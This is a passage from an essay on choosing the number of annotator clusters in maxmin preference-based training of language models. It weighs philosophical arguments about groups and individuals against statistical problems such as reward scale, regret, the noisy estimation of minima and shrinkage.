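Rawls wanted people to agree in advance on a few general positions from which to judge a society's institutions. A society contains endlessly many positions (farmers, dairy farmers, wheat farmers and so on), and nobody could judge from all of them at once. Institutions also cannot protect everyone's interests in every narrowly defined position. Free trade, for example, may benefit the least advantaged and still ruin a particular industry. Rawls regarded averaging as part of the principle, which he called a "limited aggregative principle", rather than a rough substitute for finding the worst-off individual. He admitted that any particular cutoff is somewhat ad hoc.

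A developer who settles on a moderate $K$ can appeal to most of this. But Rawls grouped people by how much they have, whereas clustering groups them by what they prefer, and the resulting groups can be very different. In the running example with two clusters, the cluster of types b and c is worst off under policy B, with a mean reward of 0.575 against 0.6 for type a. Yet three of its four members are type-b annotators, whose reward of 0.7 is the highest anyone gets.

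Rawls also thought the number of representative positions mattered little, because the principle uses only the lowest. But the number of annotator clusters helps determine which cluster is the lowest.

Even for groups defined by how much people have, averaging is hard to defend consistently. Tungodden and Vallentyne count as least advantaged everyone whose benefits fall below a cutoff, which may depend on the whole distribution. They assume that:

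- the cutoff never falls when everyone's benefits stay the same or rise;
- the best-off are never in the group, unless all are equal;
- everyone except the best-off would be in the group if the best-off had enough;
- an outcome is more just than another if all those who are least advantaged in either outcome do at least as well in it, and at least one of them does better.

They then prove that, if judgements about which outcome is more just never form a cycle, an outcome that is worse for the worst-off position can never be the more just one. A cutoff at the average meets these conditions, so it allows little trading of the lowest person's interests against those of others in the group. A fixed cutoff allows more. For example, with a cutoff of 10, one rule they discuss ranks benefits of 1, 10 and 10 above 2, 9 and 9.

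The theorem does not apply to clusters of preferences because their membership does not depend on who does well under a policy. Clusters therefore allow the kind of averaging Rawls wanted, though he would not have chosen these groups.

### The case for individuals

On the opposing view, a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects. In his 1977 lecture *The Justification of Equality*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel proposes looking for the outcome that is "least unacceptable to the person to whom it is most unacceptable". T. M. Scanlon's contractualism has a similar structure. It holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, people must object on their own behalf, not a group's, so many small complaints cannot together outweigh one large one.

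A cluster mean adds up the complaints of the annotators in the cluster, so the choice of $K$ determines which complaints are added together. With two clusters, replacing policy C with policy B raises the reward of each type-b annotator by 0.2 and lowers that of the type-c annotator by 0.3. Their cluster mean rises by 0.075, so the change counts as an improvement for the cluster even though the type-c annotator loses more than half her reward without compensation. Nagel notes the same feature in Rawls's principle: the number of people affected matters within a class, where conflicting interests are averaged, but not between classes.

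Defenders of groups can reply that the number of people affected should matter. Suppose either one person will suffer agony for a hundred years or a million people will each suffer it for a hundred years less a day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this case, taken from Derek Parfit's work, as a difficulty for contractualism. Comparing people one at a time favours sparing the single person, as does the maxmin objective with $K=n$, because she would suffer a day longer than any one of the million. Nagel himself doubts that any plausible theory can ignore the number of people altogether, and treats equality as one value among several.

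Contractualists have an answer that takes the number of people into account without adding their complaints together. If five swimmers are stranded on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock, each of the five can object that tossing a coin treats her as if she were not there. The one person's claim balances that of one of the five, and the claims of the other four then break the tie. Contractualists can extend this to the case of agony by treating complaints of almost equal strength as equal. The argument doesn't work for plain maxmin, which ranks two policies equally if their lowest rewards are the same, however many people receive that reward.

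Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, goes further and argues that people should be able to appeal to the total benefit their group would receive, but the people he has in mind are all equally badly off. This supports grouping people by how they fare, as Rawls did. Neither argument supports averaging over people who have similar tastes but fare differently. If a cluster's members all fare alike, the mean equals each member's reward, so the two sides agree.

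### What a cluster mean leaves out

How much a clustering hides can be calculated. Let $\bar u$ be the average reward of all annotators and $V_k$ the variance of rewards within cluster $k$. The total variance is then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (u_i-\bar u)^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^K w_k(\bar u_k-\bar u)^2}_{\text{between clusters}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^K w_k V_k}_{\text{within clusters}}.$$

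The reason is that each person's distance from the overall average equals her distance from her cluster mean plus the cluster mean's distance from the overall average. When we square this sum and add up the squares over everyone, the cross terms cancel, because distances from a cluster mean add up to zero within the cluster.

Economists split income inequality in the same way, often with the Theil index, which also divides exactly into these two parts. An estimate of world inequality that uses only each country's average income includes inequality between countries but omits inequality within them, so it is too low whenever people in the same country have different incomes.

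Under policy B, the total variance in the running example is 0.0189. With two clusters, only 0.00015 of this, less than 1%, is between clusters, so a developer who looked at the two means, 0.6 and 0.575, would conclude that policy B treats everyone almost equally. With three clusters, all of the variance is between clusters. Splitting a cluster can only move variance from within clusters to between them, so measured inequality between clusters rises or stays the same with each split, even if nobody's reward changes.

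The within-cluster variance $V_k$ also limits how far any member can fall below the cluster mean. In a cluster of $m$ people, the limit is $\sqrt{(m-1)V_k}$. The type-c annotator is at this limit under policy B. Her cluster has four members and a variance of 0.0469, so the limit is $\sqrt{3\times0.0469}=0.375$, which is how far she falls below the mean of 0.575. The limit is weak for large clusters. If 100 people have a standard deviation of only 0.05, one of them could still be almost 0.5 below the mean.

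### Whom an annotator stands for

The philosophical arguments concern the people a policy affects, who are mostly users. Annotators are at best a sample of them, so protecting every annotator is different from protecting every user, even with $K=n$.

Suppose the $n$ annotators are a random sample of users, and the developer chose the policy without using this sample. If no two users have the same reward, about $1/(n+1)$ of users are expected to be worse off than the worst-off annotator. With ten annotators that is 9%, or about 90,000 of a million users. With 1,000 annotators it is 0.1%. So $K=n$ becomes a stricter standard as the developer hires more annotators, even though the users are the same. If she picks the policy to suit her annotators, the share of users worse off than all of them will usually be higher.

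Chance also determines whether a small group appears in the sample. A group that makes up 1% of users is missing from a random sample of ten with probability $0.99^{10}\approx0.90$. If the objective is an ordinary average, the group still gets 1% of the weight on average over many samples. If the objective is to maximize the minimum reward across clusters, and each type has its own cluster, the group gets no protection in about nine samples out of ten and may determine the whole policy in the rest.

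Real annotators are rarely a random sample. An annotator with unusual choices may be the only one who speaks a language that millions of users share, or she may have misread the instructions and represent nobody. Survey researchers correct for a skewed sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, and a developer can do the same when computing a cluster mean. But reweighting whole clusters does not help, because the minimum does not depend on their shares. For example, in simulations based on national polls, Chidambaram and colleagues made Pakistan 35% of their users and Indonesia 20%, although Indonesia has more people. Correcting these shares would change an average over countries, but not the minimum of the four countries' means.

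A developer who uses many clusters has to decide which of the small ones represent real users, and she cannot tell from the annotators' choices alone.

### Zero points and scales

The maxmin objective also has to compare one cluster's reward with another's. Let $v_i(x,y)$ be how good response $y$ really is for annotator $i$, measured on a scale that is the same for everyone, and let $c_i>0$ be how consistently she chooses the better response. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

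$$P_i(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(c_i\,[\,v_i(x,y)-v_i(x,y')\,]\big).$$

A reward function of the form $r_i(x,y)=c_i\,v_i(x,y)+b_i(x)$ fits an annotator's choices equally well whatever the function $b_i$ is. She only compares responses to the same prompt, so the zero point of her reward is arbitrary for each prompt. Averaged over prompts, $b_i$ adds a constant to her reward. No policy can change this constant, but it may determine whether she counts as worst off.

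The scale is ambiguous because choices reveal only the product of $c_i$ and the difference in $v_i$. An annotator who chooses one response 73% of the time may have a strong preference but choose carelessly, or have a weak preference but choose carefully.

More data does not make rewards comparable between people. Chidambaram and colleagues show that, if rewards are linear in known features, enough varied comparisons from one person uniquely determine her feature weights. But they obtain the weights from the log-odds that she picks one response over another, so the weights' scale still depends on how consistently she chooses. Features that depend only on the prompt cancel out in every comparison. Choices among three or more responses have the same limitation, because the usual model for them also depends only on reward differences.

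With $K$ clusters, there are $K$ zero points and $K$ scales. Applying the same shift and the same positive rescaling to every cluster doesn't change which one is lowest, so the developer has to supply only $2(K-1)$ numbers. That is none for one cluster, four for three clusters, and 18 if ten annotators each have their own. The training loop of Chakraborty and colleagues compares the fitted models' scores directly. Each fitted model's zero point comes from the network's initialization and training, and carries no information about who is worse off.

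Rescaling rewards can change the chosen policy, as adding a constant did earlier. Suppose the type-c annotator chooses four times as consistently as the others, so that her fitted rewards for policies A, B and C are 0.4, 0.8 and 2.0. With three clusters, the lowest rewards become 0.4 under A, 0.6 under B and 0.5 under C, so the developer picks B. If she had been only as consistent as the others, the developer would have picked C, the annotator's favourite.

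Rawls avoided comparing satisfactions by comparing primary goods, such as income, opportunities and liberties, which people want whatever else they want. A developer could similarly measure whether responses are accurate, readable and in the user's language. These measures have the same zero and scale for everyone, but they replace the annotators' own judgement of what is good for them. Scanlon, whom Nagel quotes, would accept that. He argues that a person's willingness to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god does not give him as strong a claim to help with the monument as he would have to help getting food. If Scanlon is right, even a perfect common scale for the strength of annotators' preferences would not settle who has the stronger claim.

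Another option is to measure each cluster's gain over the reference policy. A score of zero then means no change. The reference policy always scores zero, and any policy that makes some cluster worse off scores less, so such a policy can never replace the reference. Adding clusters can therefore rule out more policies. If policy C is the reference, a developer with two clusters moves to policy B, which raises both cluster means. With three clusters she stays with C, because B would lower the type-c annotator's reward.

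### Regret

Chidambaram and colleagues compare each cluster with what it could have had. In its simplest form, the regret of cluster $k$ under policy $\pi$ is

$$\rho_k(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\bar u_k(\pi')-\bar u_k(\pi),$$

and the developer picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A constant added to the cluster's rewards appears in both terms and cancels, so no zero point is needed. This suits methods based on DPO, which recover each cluster's reward from its own policy $\pi_k^*$ as $\beta\log(\pi_k^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus an unknown constant for each prompt.

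In the running example, the best available rewards are 0.9 for type a, 0.7 for type b and 0.5 for type c. The last three columns of the table give the largest regret for each number of clusters.

| Policy | Type a | Type b | Type c | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | **0** | **0.25** | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.3 | **0.3** |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

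With two clusters, the developer keeps policy A, because type a would lose 0.3 under B, while the other cluster loses only 0.25 under A. With three clusters, she picks B. The choices under the maxmin objective were A, B and C.

For any policy, the largest regret can only rise or stay the same when clusters are split. Suppose cluster $S$ splits into parts $S_1,\dots,S_m$ with shares $s_j=|S_j|/|S|$. Its mean is the weighted average of the parts' means, and no single policy can do better for a part than that part's own best policy. Hence

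$$\max_{\pi'}\bar u_S(\pi')=\max_{\pi'}\sum_j s_j\,\bar u_{S_j}(\pi')\;\le\;\sum_j s_j\max_{\pi'}\bar u_{S_j}(\pi').$$

Subtracting $\bar u_S(\pi)=\sum_j s_j\,\bar u_{S_j}(\pi)$ from both sides gives

$$\rho_S(\pi)\;\le\;\sum_j s_j\,\rho_{S_j}(\pi)\;\le\;\max_j\rho_{S_j}(\pi).$$

This holds for every cluster and every policy, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret cannot fall either. In the table it rises from 0 to 0.25 to 0.3.

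Regret can rise even when the lowest reward stays the same. Policy C gives everyone 0.5, so its lowest cluster mean is 0.5 for every $K$, but its largest regret rises from 0.17 with one cluster to 0.4 with two. This happens because the best policy for a mixed cluster is a compromise among its members, but once they are split into separate clusters, each group's reward is compared with what it would get under its own best policy.

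The rule that Chidambaram and colleagues use differs slightly:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{\lambda\in\Delta_K}\;\sum_{k=1}^K\lambda_k\,[R_k(\pi)]^+ + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad R_k(\pi)=\bar u_k(\pi_k^*)-\bar u_k(\pi).$$

$[z]^+$ is the larger of $z$ and zero. The benchmark $\pi_k^*$ is the policy that maximizes the cluster's reward minus the drift penalty, so a policy that drifts further can give the cluster a higher reward before the penalty. Regret would then be negative, and the rule counts it as zero.

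The refinement result can fail with this benchmark. Let $\beta=1$, and suppose there are two equally common prompts, each with a good response and a bad one that the reference policy chooses with equal probability. The bad response always has a reward of 0. For one group, the good response has a reward of 3 on the first prompt and 7 on the second. For another group of the same size, it has a reward of 7 on the first and 3 on the second. A policy that chooses the good response 98% of the time has a regret of 0.067 for the two groups together but only 0.026 for each group separately.

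The result also holds if the developer subtracts the drift penalty from the rewards of both policies before comparing them, because the penalty is the same for every cluster. Chakraborty and colleagues define a difference of this kind, the alignment gap, and use it to measure how far ordinary RLHF falls short for a group. In training, however, they maximise the lowest reward rather than minimise the largest shortfall.

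### What regret assumes

Regret doesn't depend on the zero point of each cluster's rewards, but it still depends on their scale. If the type-c annotator's rewards are again multiplied by four, her regrets become 1.6, 1.2 and 0, and with three clusters the developer picks C instead of B. Answering carefully therefore prevents this annotator from getting her favourite policy under the maxmin objective, but gets it for her under regret. Dividing each cluster's regret by the difference between its best and worst available rewards would also remove the dependence on scale. In the example, the developer would then pick A, B and B as the number of clusters grows. But this assumes that the difference between worst and best matters equally to every cluster, including one that hardly cares which policy it gets.

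The table collects the choices under these different ways of comparing clusters. They agree when $K=1$, where there is nothing to compare.

| What the developer compares | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward, on a known common scale | A | B | C |
| Lowest gain over policy A | A | A | A |
| Lowest gain over policy B | A | B | B |
| Lowest gain over policy C | A | B | C |
| Largest regret | A | A | B |
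| Largest regret, as a share of each cluster's range | A | B | B |

Chidambaram and colleagues' rule also relies on the clustering. They assume that the algorithm has identified the groups correctly and that each policy $\pi_k^*$ is optimal for its group's true reward. A developer has to train one such policy per cluster before computing any regrets, and an error in one of them changes the standard for judging that cluster.

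People who care about how badly off someone is have a deeper objection to regret, which measures only the size of a loss. Under policy B, types a and c have equal claims because both have a regret of 0.3, although type a has a reward of 0.6 and type c only 0.2. Two medical cases from Parfit show the difference. In the first, Jack will die at 30 and several others at 70, and doctors can give either Jack 40 more years or each of the others five. Regret and maxmin both favour Jack. In the second, everyone will die at 30, and doctors can give either Jack alone 40 more years or everyone, including Jack, five. Treating Jack alone leaves each of the others with a regret of five years, while treating everyone leaves Jack with a regret of 35. Minimising the largest individual regret therefore favours treating Jack alone, even if there are a million others. Parfit calls that conclusion clearly false.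 Maxmin favours treating everyone, since the lowest age at death is then 35 instead of 30.

Regret also depends on policies that would never be selected. If the running example also had a policy D that gave type c a reward of 1 and everyone else 0, D's largest regret would be 0.9, so it would not be selected. But D would raise the type-c annotator's best available reward from 0.5 to 1, which would increase her regret under every other policy. With three clusters, the largest regrets would then be 0.9 under A, 0.8 under B and 0.5 under C, so the choice would move from B to C. A cluster can therefore gain influence when one policy gives it an unusually high reward. Adding D would not change the choice under the maxmin objective.

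When no policy can satisfy one of the clusters, a regret objective works better than a maxmin objective. If that cluster has the lowest reward, 0.05, under every policy, maxmin rates all policies equally. The cluster's regret is always zero, so the regret objective compares policies only by the clusters whose rewards they can change.

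## Errors in the estimated worst case when clusters are many and small

A developer has to estimate each cluster's true mean reward from labels, the single judgements that annotators supply. With a fixed number of labels, adding clusters leaves fewer for each, so every estimate becomes noisier. Taking the minimum adds a second error, because the cluster with the lowest estimate is often one whose labels were low by chance.

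### The expected size of the error

Fix a policy, and split $N$ labels equally among $K$ clusters. Suppose each label measures its cluster's mean reward with no systematic error but with random noise of standard deviation $s$. A cluster's estimate averages $N/K$ labels, so its standard error, the typical size of its error, is $s\sqrt{K/N}$. If every cluster has the same true mean $u$ and the errors are independent and normal, the estimates are

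$$\hat u_k = u + s\sqrt{K/N}\,Z_k,$$

where the $Z_k$ are independent standard normal draws. It follows that

$$\mathbb E\big[\min_k \hat u_k\big] = u - s\sqrt{K/N}\;e_K, \qquad e_K = -\,\mathbb E\big[\min_k Z_k\big].$$

The number $e_K$ is the expected size of the lowest of $K$ draws. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) approximate it by $(0.2069\ln\ln K+0.942)^4$ in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The table uses $N=1{,}000$ and $s=1$.

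| $K$ | Labels per cluster | Standard error | $e_K$ | Expected error of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.04 | 0.56 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.07 | 1.16 | −0.08 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.54 | −0.15 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.32 | 2.51 | −0.79 |

Between 10 and 100 clusters, the standard error grows by a factor of 3.2 and $e_K$ by a factor of 1.6, so most of the increase in error comes from having less data in each cluster. Splitting clusters can also lower the true minimum. If the lowest score drops by 0.15 when a developer moves from one cluster to ten, she can't tell from the drop alone whether she has found a badly served group or divided one population into ten samples.

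For choice data, $s=1$ is too low. One choice between two responses carries information $p(1-p)$ about their reward difference, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first. This is at most ¼. The standard error from $n$ choices is therefore at least about $2/\sqrt n$, so $s\ge2$. If annotators choose one response 95% of the time, $s$ is about 4.6.

Fitting a whole reward function takes even more data. In the error bound Mukherjee and colleagues use for a group's reward model, the squared error grows with the number of features and shrinks as the group's number of labels increases. Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, but a cluster in the last row of the table has only ten labels.

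### What the calculation assumes

The error is largest when the clusters' true means are equal. If one cluster is far worse off than the rest, it nearly always has the lowest estimate too, and the error almost disappears. Whatever the true means, the lowest of several unbiased estimates is never too high on average. Van Hasselt proves the equivalent result for the highest estimate in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013). He also cites a limit on the error that holds for any true means and any shape of noise. For clusters of equal size, this limit is $s\sqrt{K(K-1)/N}$, or 0.30 for ten clusters in the table, about twice the value for normal noise.

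No formula corrects the error in every case, because the right correction depends on how far apart the true means are. One method splits the labels, using one half to find the lowest cluster and the other half to estimate its mean. This tends to overestimate the lowest mean instead, because the cluster chosen from the first half sometimes has a higher true mean. Van Hasselt recounts an experiment in which researchers tuned a classifier whose true error rate was 50%. The lowest error rate among the settings they tried was 41.7%, and a version of the splitting method gave 54.2%.

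The calculation also assumes that the developer formed the clusters without using these labels. If she used the same labels to form the clusters and to estimate their rewards, the clustering can group people by random error in their estimates. For example, if 100 annotators with identical true rewards are split at random into two halves, the lower half's estimated mean is on average 0.08 of an individual's standard error too low. Splitting them by their estimated rewards instead increases that error to 0.80. Real clustering compares people on many responses at once, so it will usually cause a smaller error in the same direction.

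Auditors of machine-learning models face the same problem when they compare accuracy between demographic groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people divided equally among 5 to 150 groups. Every measure of inequality they tested, including the gap between the best and worst group, was too large on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time for each of 100 groups of 50 people, the worst group's measured accuracy will be around 65%.

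Resampling the data, a common way to attach a margin of error, did not help. When the simulated groups were equally well served, the resulting 95% intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero. The variance does have an exact correction, though:

$$\mathbb E[\text{measured variance}] = \text{true variance} + \text{average squared standard error}.$$

Subtracting the last term removes the error, and Lum and colleagues derive a second correction for the resampled intervals. On census data, the uncorrected intervals implied that a model's true positive rate differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero. A developer can run this check on her clusters before she trains a model to raise the lowest cluster's reward. If ten cluster means have a measured variance of 0.012 and a squared standard error of 0.010, most of the apparent inequality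 could be noise.

### How noise changes the chosen policy

If the true means are equal, the cluster that maxmin training favours is determined by chance, and it is more likely to be a small cluster because small clusters have noisier estimates. Suppose nine clusters have a standard error of 0.05 and one small cluster has a standard error of 0.3. The small cluster comes out lowest about 40% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten standard errors were equal. The reward models stay fixed during training, so their errors don't average out over the rounds, and the policy learns the small cluster's errors along with its preferences.

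The error also varies by policy and is largest for one that treats all clusters alike, the kind maxmin is meant to find. The next table shows the average of the lowest estimate under each policy when each annotator in the running example has her own cluster.

| Standard error | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.50** |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.16 | **0.19** |
| 0.3 | −0.03 | **0.05** | 0.04 |
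| 1 | **−0.95** | −0.97 | −1.04 |

Without noise, policy C leads by 0.3. Its lead almost vanishes at a standard error of 0.2. On average, policy B is ahead at 0.3, and the utilitarian choice, A, is ahead at 1. At $s=2$, these rows correspond to 100, 44 and 4 choices per annotator. Adding noise therefore has the opposite effect to adding clusters. When the noise is large, each of the ten annotators is about equally likely to have the lowest estimate, so the average of the minimum ranks the policies by their ordinary mean reward. A developer gets only one draw of the noise in a single run and may end up with any of the three policies.

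A careless annotator can have the same effect as bad luck. Suppose one type-a annotator clicks at random, and her fitted rewards are 0 under policy A, 0.3 under B and 0.1 under C. Everyone else's estimates are exact. With $K=n$, the lowest estimated rewards are now 0, 0.2 and 0.1, so the developer picks B and the type-c annotator loses 0.3. With three clusters, the careless annotator is one of six in the type-a cluster. That cluster's mean under policy C falls only to 0.43, and the developer still picks C.

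Mukherjee and colleagues state a result that suggests such cases are common. In their analysis, the worst-off group is the one with the flattest preferences, and the preferences of a person who clicks at random look as flat as possible. The result can hold only if something fixes the groups' zero points, which don't affect how flat preferences are. They also bound the number of labels that suffices to identify the worst-off group. In the bound's main case, this number grows with the fourth power of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ measures how much flatter that group's preferences are than the next group's, so halving $\Delta$ multiplies the number by 16.

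### The opposite error

The analysis so far assumes that the policy was chosen without using the reward estimates. Training instead searches for a policy with a high estimated reward, so it tends to find policies whose rewards the model overestimates. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes the general problem, known as the optimizer's curse, in which the decision with the best estimated value usually turns out worse than estimated. The drift penalty limits this error but does not remove it.

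The maxmin objective has both errors because it takes a minimum over clusters and then a maximum over policies. Which error is larger depends on the number of clusters and policies. Suppose all policies are equally good for two clusters, and every estimate has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. With two policies, the selected policy's lowest estimated score is on average $0.10\sigma$ too low. With ten, it is $0.67\sigma$ too high. A language model can implement far more than ten policies, though the errors in their scores are correlated because the same reward models score them all.

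A maxmin policy can therefore have an inflated score while serving the wrong cluster. New labels on the finished policy would reveal the inflation, but identifying the worst-off cluster from them would still be prone to error, because the lowest of several new estimates is again too low on average.

### Minimum sizes and confidence bounds

The simplest remedy is to forbid small clusters. With 1,000 labels and $s=1$, keeping the expected error below 0.1 allows six equal clusters of about 167 labels. With $s=2$ it allows three. A developer who wants 100 clusters at $s=1$ needs about 63,000 labels. (Sample-size bounds for groups fixed in advance make similar demands.)

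But a minimum cluster size removes protection from the people a large $K$ was meant to help. If every cluster in the running example must have at least two members, the type-c annotator has to share a cluster with another type. If she is grouped with type b, the developer picks policy B instead of C. Lum and colleagues make the same objection to audits that drop small groups, because doing so may exclude people who are already marginalised.

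Confidence bounds keep the small clusters but take account of their noise. Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, studied an economic problem with the same structure, in which an unknown quantity lies below each of many estimated limits and the lowest limit is the most informative. They add a multiple of the standard error to each estimate before taking the minimum:

$$\min_k\,\big[\hat u_k + c\,\mathrm{se}_k\big].$$

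The correction adds $c$ standard errors to each cluster's estimate before taking the minimum, with $c$ chosen so that, in large samples, the result is at least as high as the true minimum with a probability of at least one half. For ten independent clusters with normal errors, $c=1.5$ is enough. Suppose a large cluster has an estimate of 0.45 with a standard error of 0.02, and a small one has an estimate of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.2. The adjusted values are 0.48 and 0.60, so training now prioritizes the large cluster. The small cluster gets priority only if its labels show a deficit too large to attribute to chance, so the people with the least data have to show the largest deficit.

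To protect against the optimizer's curse, a developer would instead subtract a margin, so that the policy gets no credit for rewards the data cannot support. With the same multiple, the small cluster's value would be 0 and it would dominate the training. Mukherjee and colleagues subtract a margin, but they compute it from the whole dataset and use the same one for every group, so the order of the groups doesn't change. A developer could also use both bounds, choosing the cluster by its upper bound and then training the policy on that cluster's lower bound.

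### Shrinkage towards the population mean

Shrinkage is the standard statistical remedy for many noisy estimates. It moves each estimate towards the population mean, and moves the noisiest ones furthest:

$$\tilde u_k = \omega_k\,\hat u_k + (1-\omega_k)\,\hat u, \qquad \omega_k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_k}.$$

Here $\hat u$ is the estimated mean over all annotators, $V_k$ is the squared standard error of cluster $k$, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true cluster means. Suppose $\tau^2=0.05$ and a cluster has ten labels with $s=1$, so that $V_k=0.1$ and $\omega_k=1/3$. If the cluster's estimate is 0.2 and $\hat u=0.59$, the shrunken estimate is $0.2/3+0.59\times2/3=0.46$.

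These numbers are for the type-c annotator under policy B. The next table applies the formula to all three types, with $\tau^2=0.05$ throughout. It assumes the estimates are exactly right before shrinkage, so only shrinkage differs from the original example. The last three columns give the lowest shrunken estimate.

| Labels per annotator | Weights for a, b, c | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.46 | **0.50** |
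| 5 | 0.60, 0.43, 0.20 | **0.55** | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With ten labels each, the developer still picks policy C, but with five she picks A, which gives the type-c annotator 0.1. There are still three clusters, and she hasn't decided to care less about the worst-off.

If all clusters have the same weight $\omega$, the reason is easy to see:

$$\min_k \tilde u_k = \omega\,\min_k \hat u_k + (1-\omega)\,\hat u.$$

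Applying maxmin to shrunken estimates thus maximises a mixture of the lowest cluster mean and the overall mean. In the example, the developer picks C if $\omega$ is above about 0.30 and A if it is below. At $\omega=0$ the objective is the same as with one cluster. Choosing $\omega$ for accuracy therefore also determines how egalitarian the objective is, and a smaller annotation budget lowers $\omega$, which makes the objective less egalitarian.

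The usual weight is also wrong for estimating a minimum. It minimizes the expected squared error for each cluster but leaves the estimates too close together. If the true means are normally distributed and $\omega=0.5$, the raw estimates place the lowest cluster 41% too far below the population mean on average, while the shrunken estimates place it 29% too close. Using $\sqrt\omega$ as the weight would give the estimates the correct spread but increase the errors for individual clusters.

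Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested shrinkage for individual annotators on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated language models' responses from 0 to 100. Raj first trained a single reward model on everyone's preferences. For each of 1,394 raters, who each gave 6 to 144 ratings, Raj then fitted a straight line predicting that person's ratings from the model's scores, and shrank its slope and offset towards the population values. The table shows the typical error in predicting ratings not used to fit the lines.

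| Method | Error (points) | Change from a common line |
|---|---|---|
| One common line | 25.52 | |
| A separate line per rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the gain comes from treating raters separately, and shrinkage adds a little more. Shrinkage matters most for people with few ratings. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the common line. Shrunken lines did better than the common line from five ratings on, but worse at around three. When Raj held out whole conversations instead of random ratings, the gain from shrinkage fell to 5.88%.

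The improvement comes mostly from adjusting for how people use the scale. Shrinking the offset alone gave a gain of 7.46%, while shrinking the slope alone gave 0.74%. A line with a positive slope never changes which of two responses scores higher, so accuracy at predicting choices stayed at 68.34%. A maxmin objective with $K=n$ would still depend heavily on the offsets, because they act as zero points. From the variances Raj reports, I estimate that the weight on a rater's own offset would be about 0.56 with 6 ratings and 0.97 with 144.

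The shrunken lines predicted ratings better than the common line for 71.9% of raters and worse for 28.1%. Raj warns that people from underrepresented populations may have given fewer ratings, in which case shrinkage would move their lines furthest towards everyone else's. He recommends checking minority raters separately. He did not train a policy for the worst-off rater, so the study supports shrinkage for predicting ratings but does not show whether it helps maxmin.

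Mukherjee and colleagues share data between groups in a different way. Their reward models have a common layer, trained on everyone's labels, and a small separate part for each group. They compared this with ordinary maxmin training on school mathematics problems, where the simulated majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. The common layer raised the minority's average score when the minority supplied 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, and lowered it at 15% and 20%. At 5%, the score was 0.288 with the common layer and 0.137 without it; at 20%, it was 0.270 with the layer and 0.296 without it. One would expect this pattern if a group with enough data of its own loses more from other people's influence than it gains in precision.

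### Collecting labels where they are most needed

All these remedies take the labels as given. A developer who is still collecting them can instead reduce the noise directly, by asking for more labels from people whose preferences she represents badly. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, choose whom to ask with a social welfare function. An AI model first predicts every person's choices, and human labels replace a limited number of these predictions. Person $i$'s utility $U_i$ is one minus the average squared error of her labels, so it measures how accurately the data represent her and not how well any policy serves her. The objective is

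$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+\varepsilon)^\rho}{\rho}, \qquad \rho\le1,\ \rho\neq0,$$

with a logarithm in place of the power at $\rho=0$. The constant $\varepsilon$ is positive, and the weights $w_i$ let the developer favour a chosen group. As with the power mean, $\rho=1$ gives the weighted average, and lower values move the objective towards the lowest utility.

Nobody knows the prediction errors before collecting human labels, so the method estimates each error from the average prediction of three larger AI models. It then repeatedly picks the comparison whose human label would add most to estimated welfare. A label's value is roughly its expected correction, times the person's weight, times $(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$. Ding and colleagues prove that choosing labels step by step in this way maximises estimated welfare for a given budget.

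They tested the method on synthetic people with simulated preferences, collecting human labels for 20% of comparisons. In the collection of African personas, the worst-represented tenth had an average utility of 0.818 under random selection and 0.875 under the welfare method with equal weights and $\rho=1$. They then trained policies on the resulting data with $\rho=-5$ and double weight on a chosen tenth of the personas. These policies closed 75–86% of the gap in average predictive accuracy between training on AI labels alone and training on all the true labels.

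With equal weights, lowering the egalitarian parameter $\rho$ from 1 to −5 raised the utility of the worst-represented tenth by at most 0.29 percentage points. The effect was small partly because the utilities were already close together. Before any human labels, the African personas averaged 0.819 and their lowest tenth 0.771, so with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\rho=-5$ a correction for the lowest tenth counted only about 25% more than one for an average persona. At $\rho=1$, doubling the weight on the chosen tenth raised that group's utility by 9 to 10 points, but more than a third of the budget then went to that group, and utility was lower both on average and for the lowest tenth.

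The differences between welfare settings nearly disappeared in the trained policies. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four settings, each accuracy measure for the training personas varied by at most 0.13 points across settings, while the method beat random selection by at least 0.37 points. So most of the benefit came from finding labels that the AI model had probably got wrong, regardless of whose labels they were.

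## Whether there is a true number of clusters to find

In the running example, the true number of clusters is three, one for each type of annotator. If real annotators were like this, a developer could set $K$ to the number of types. The maxmin objective would then protect the worst-off person, and nobody would have to decide on ethical grounds how finely to divide people.

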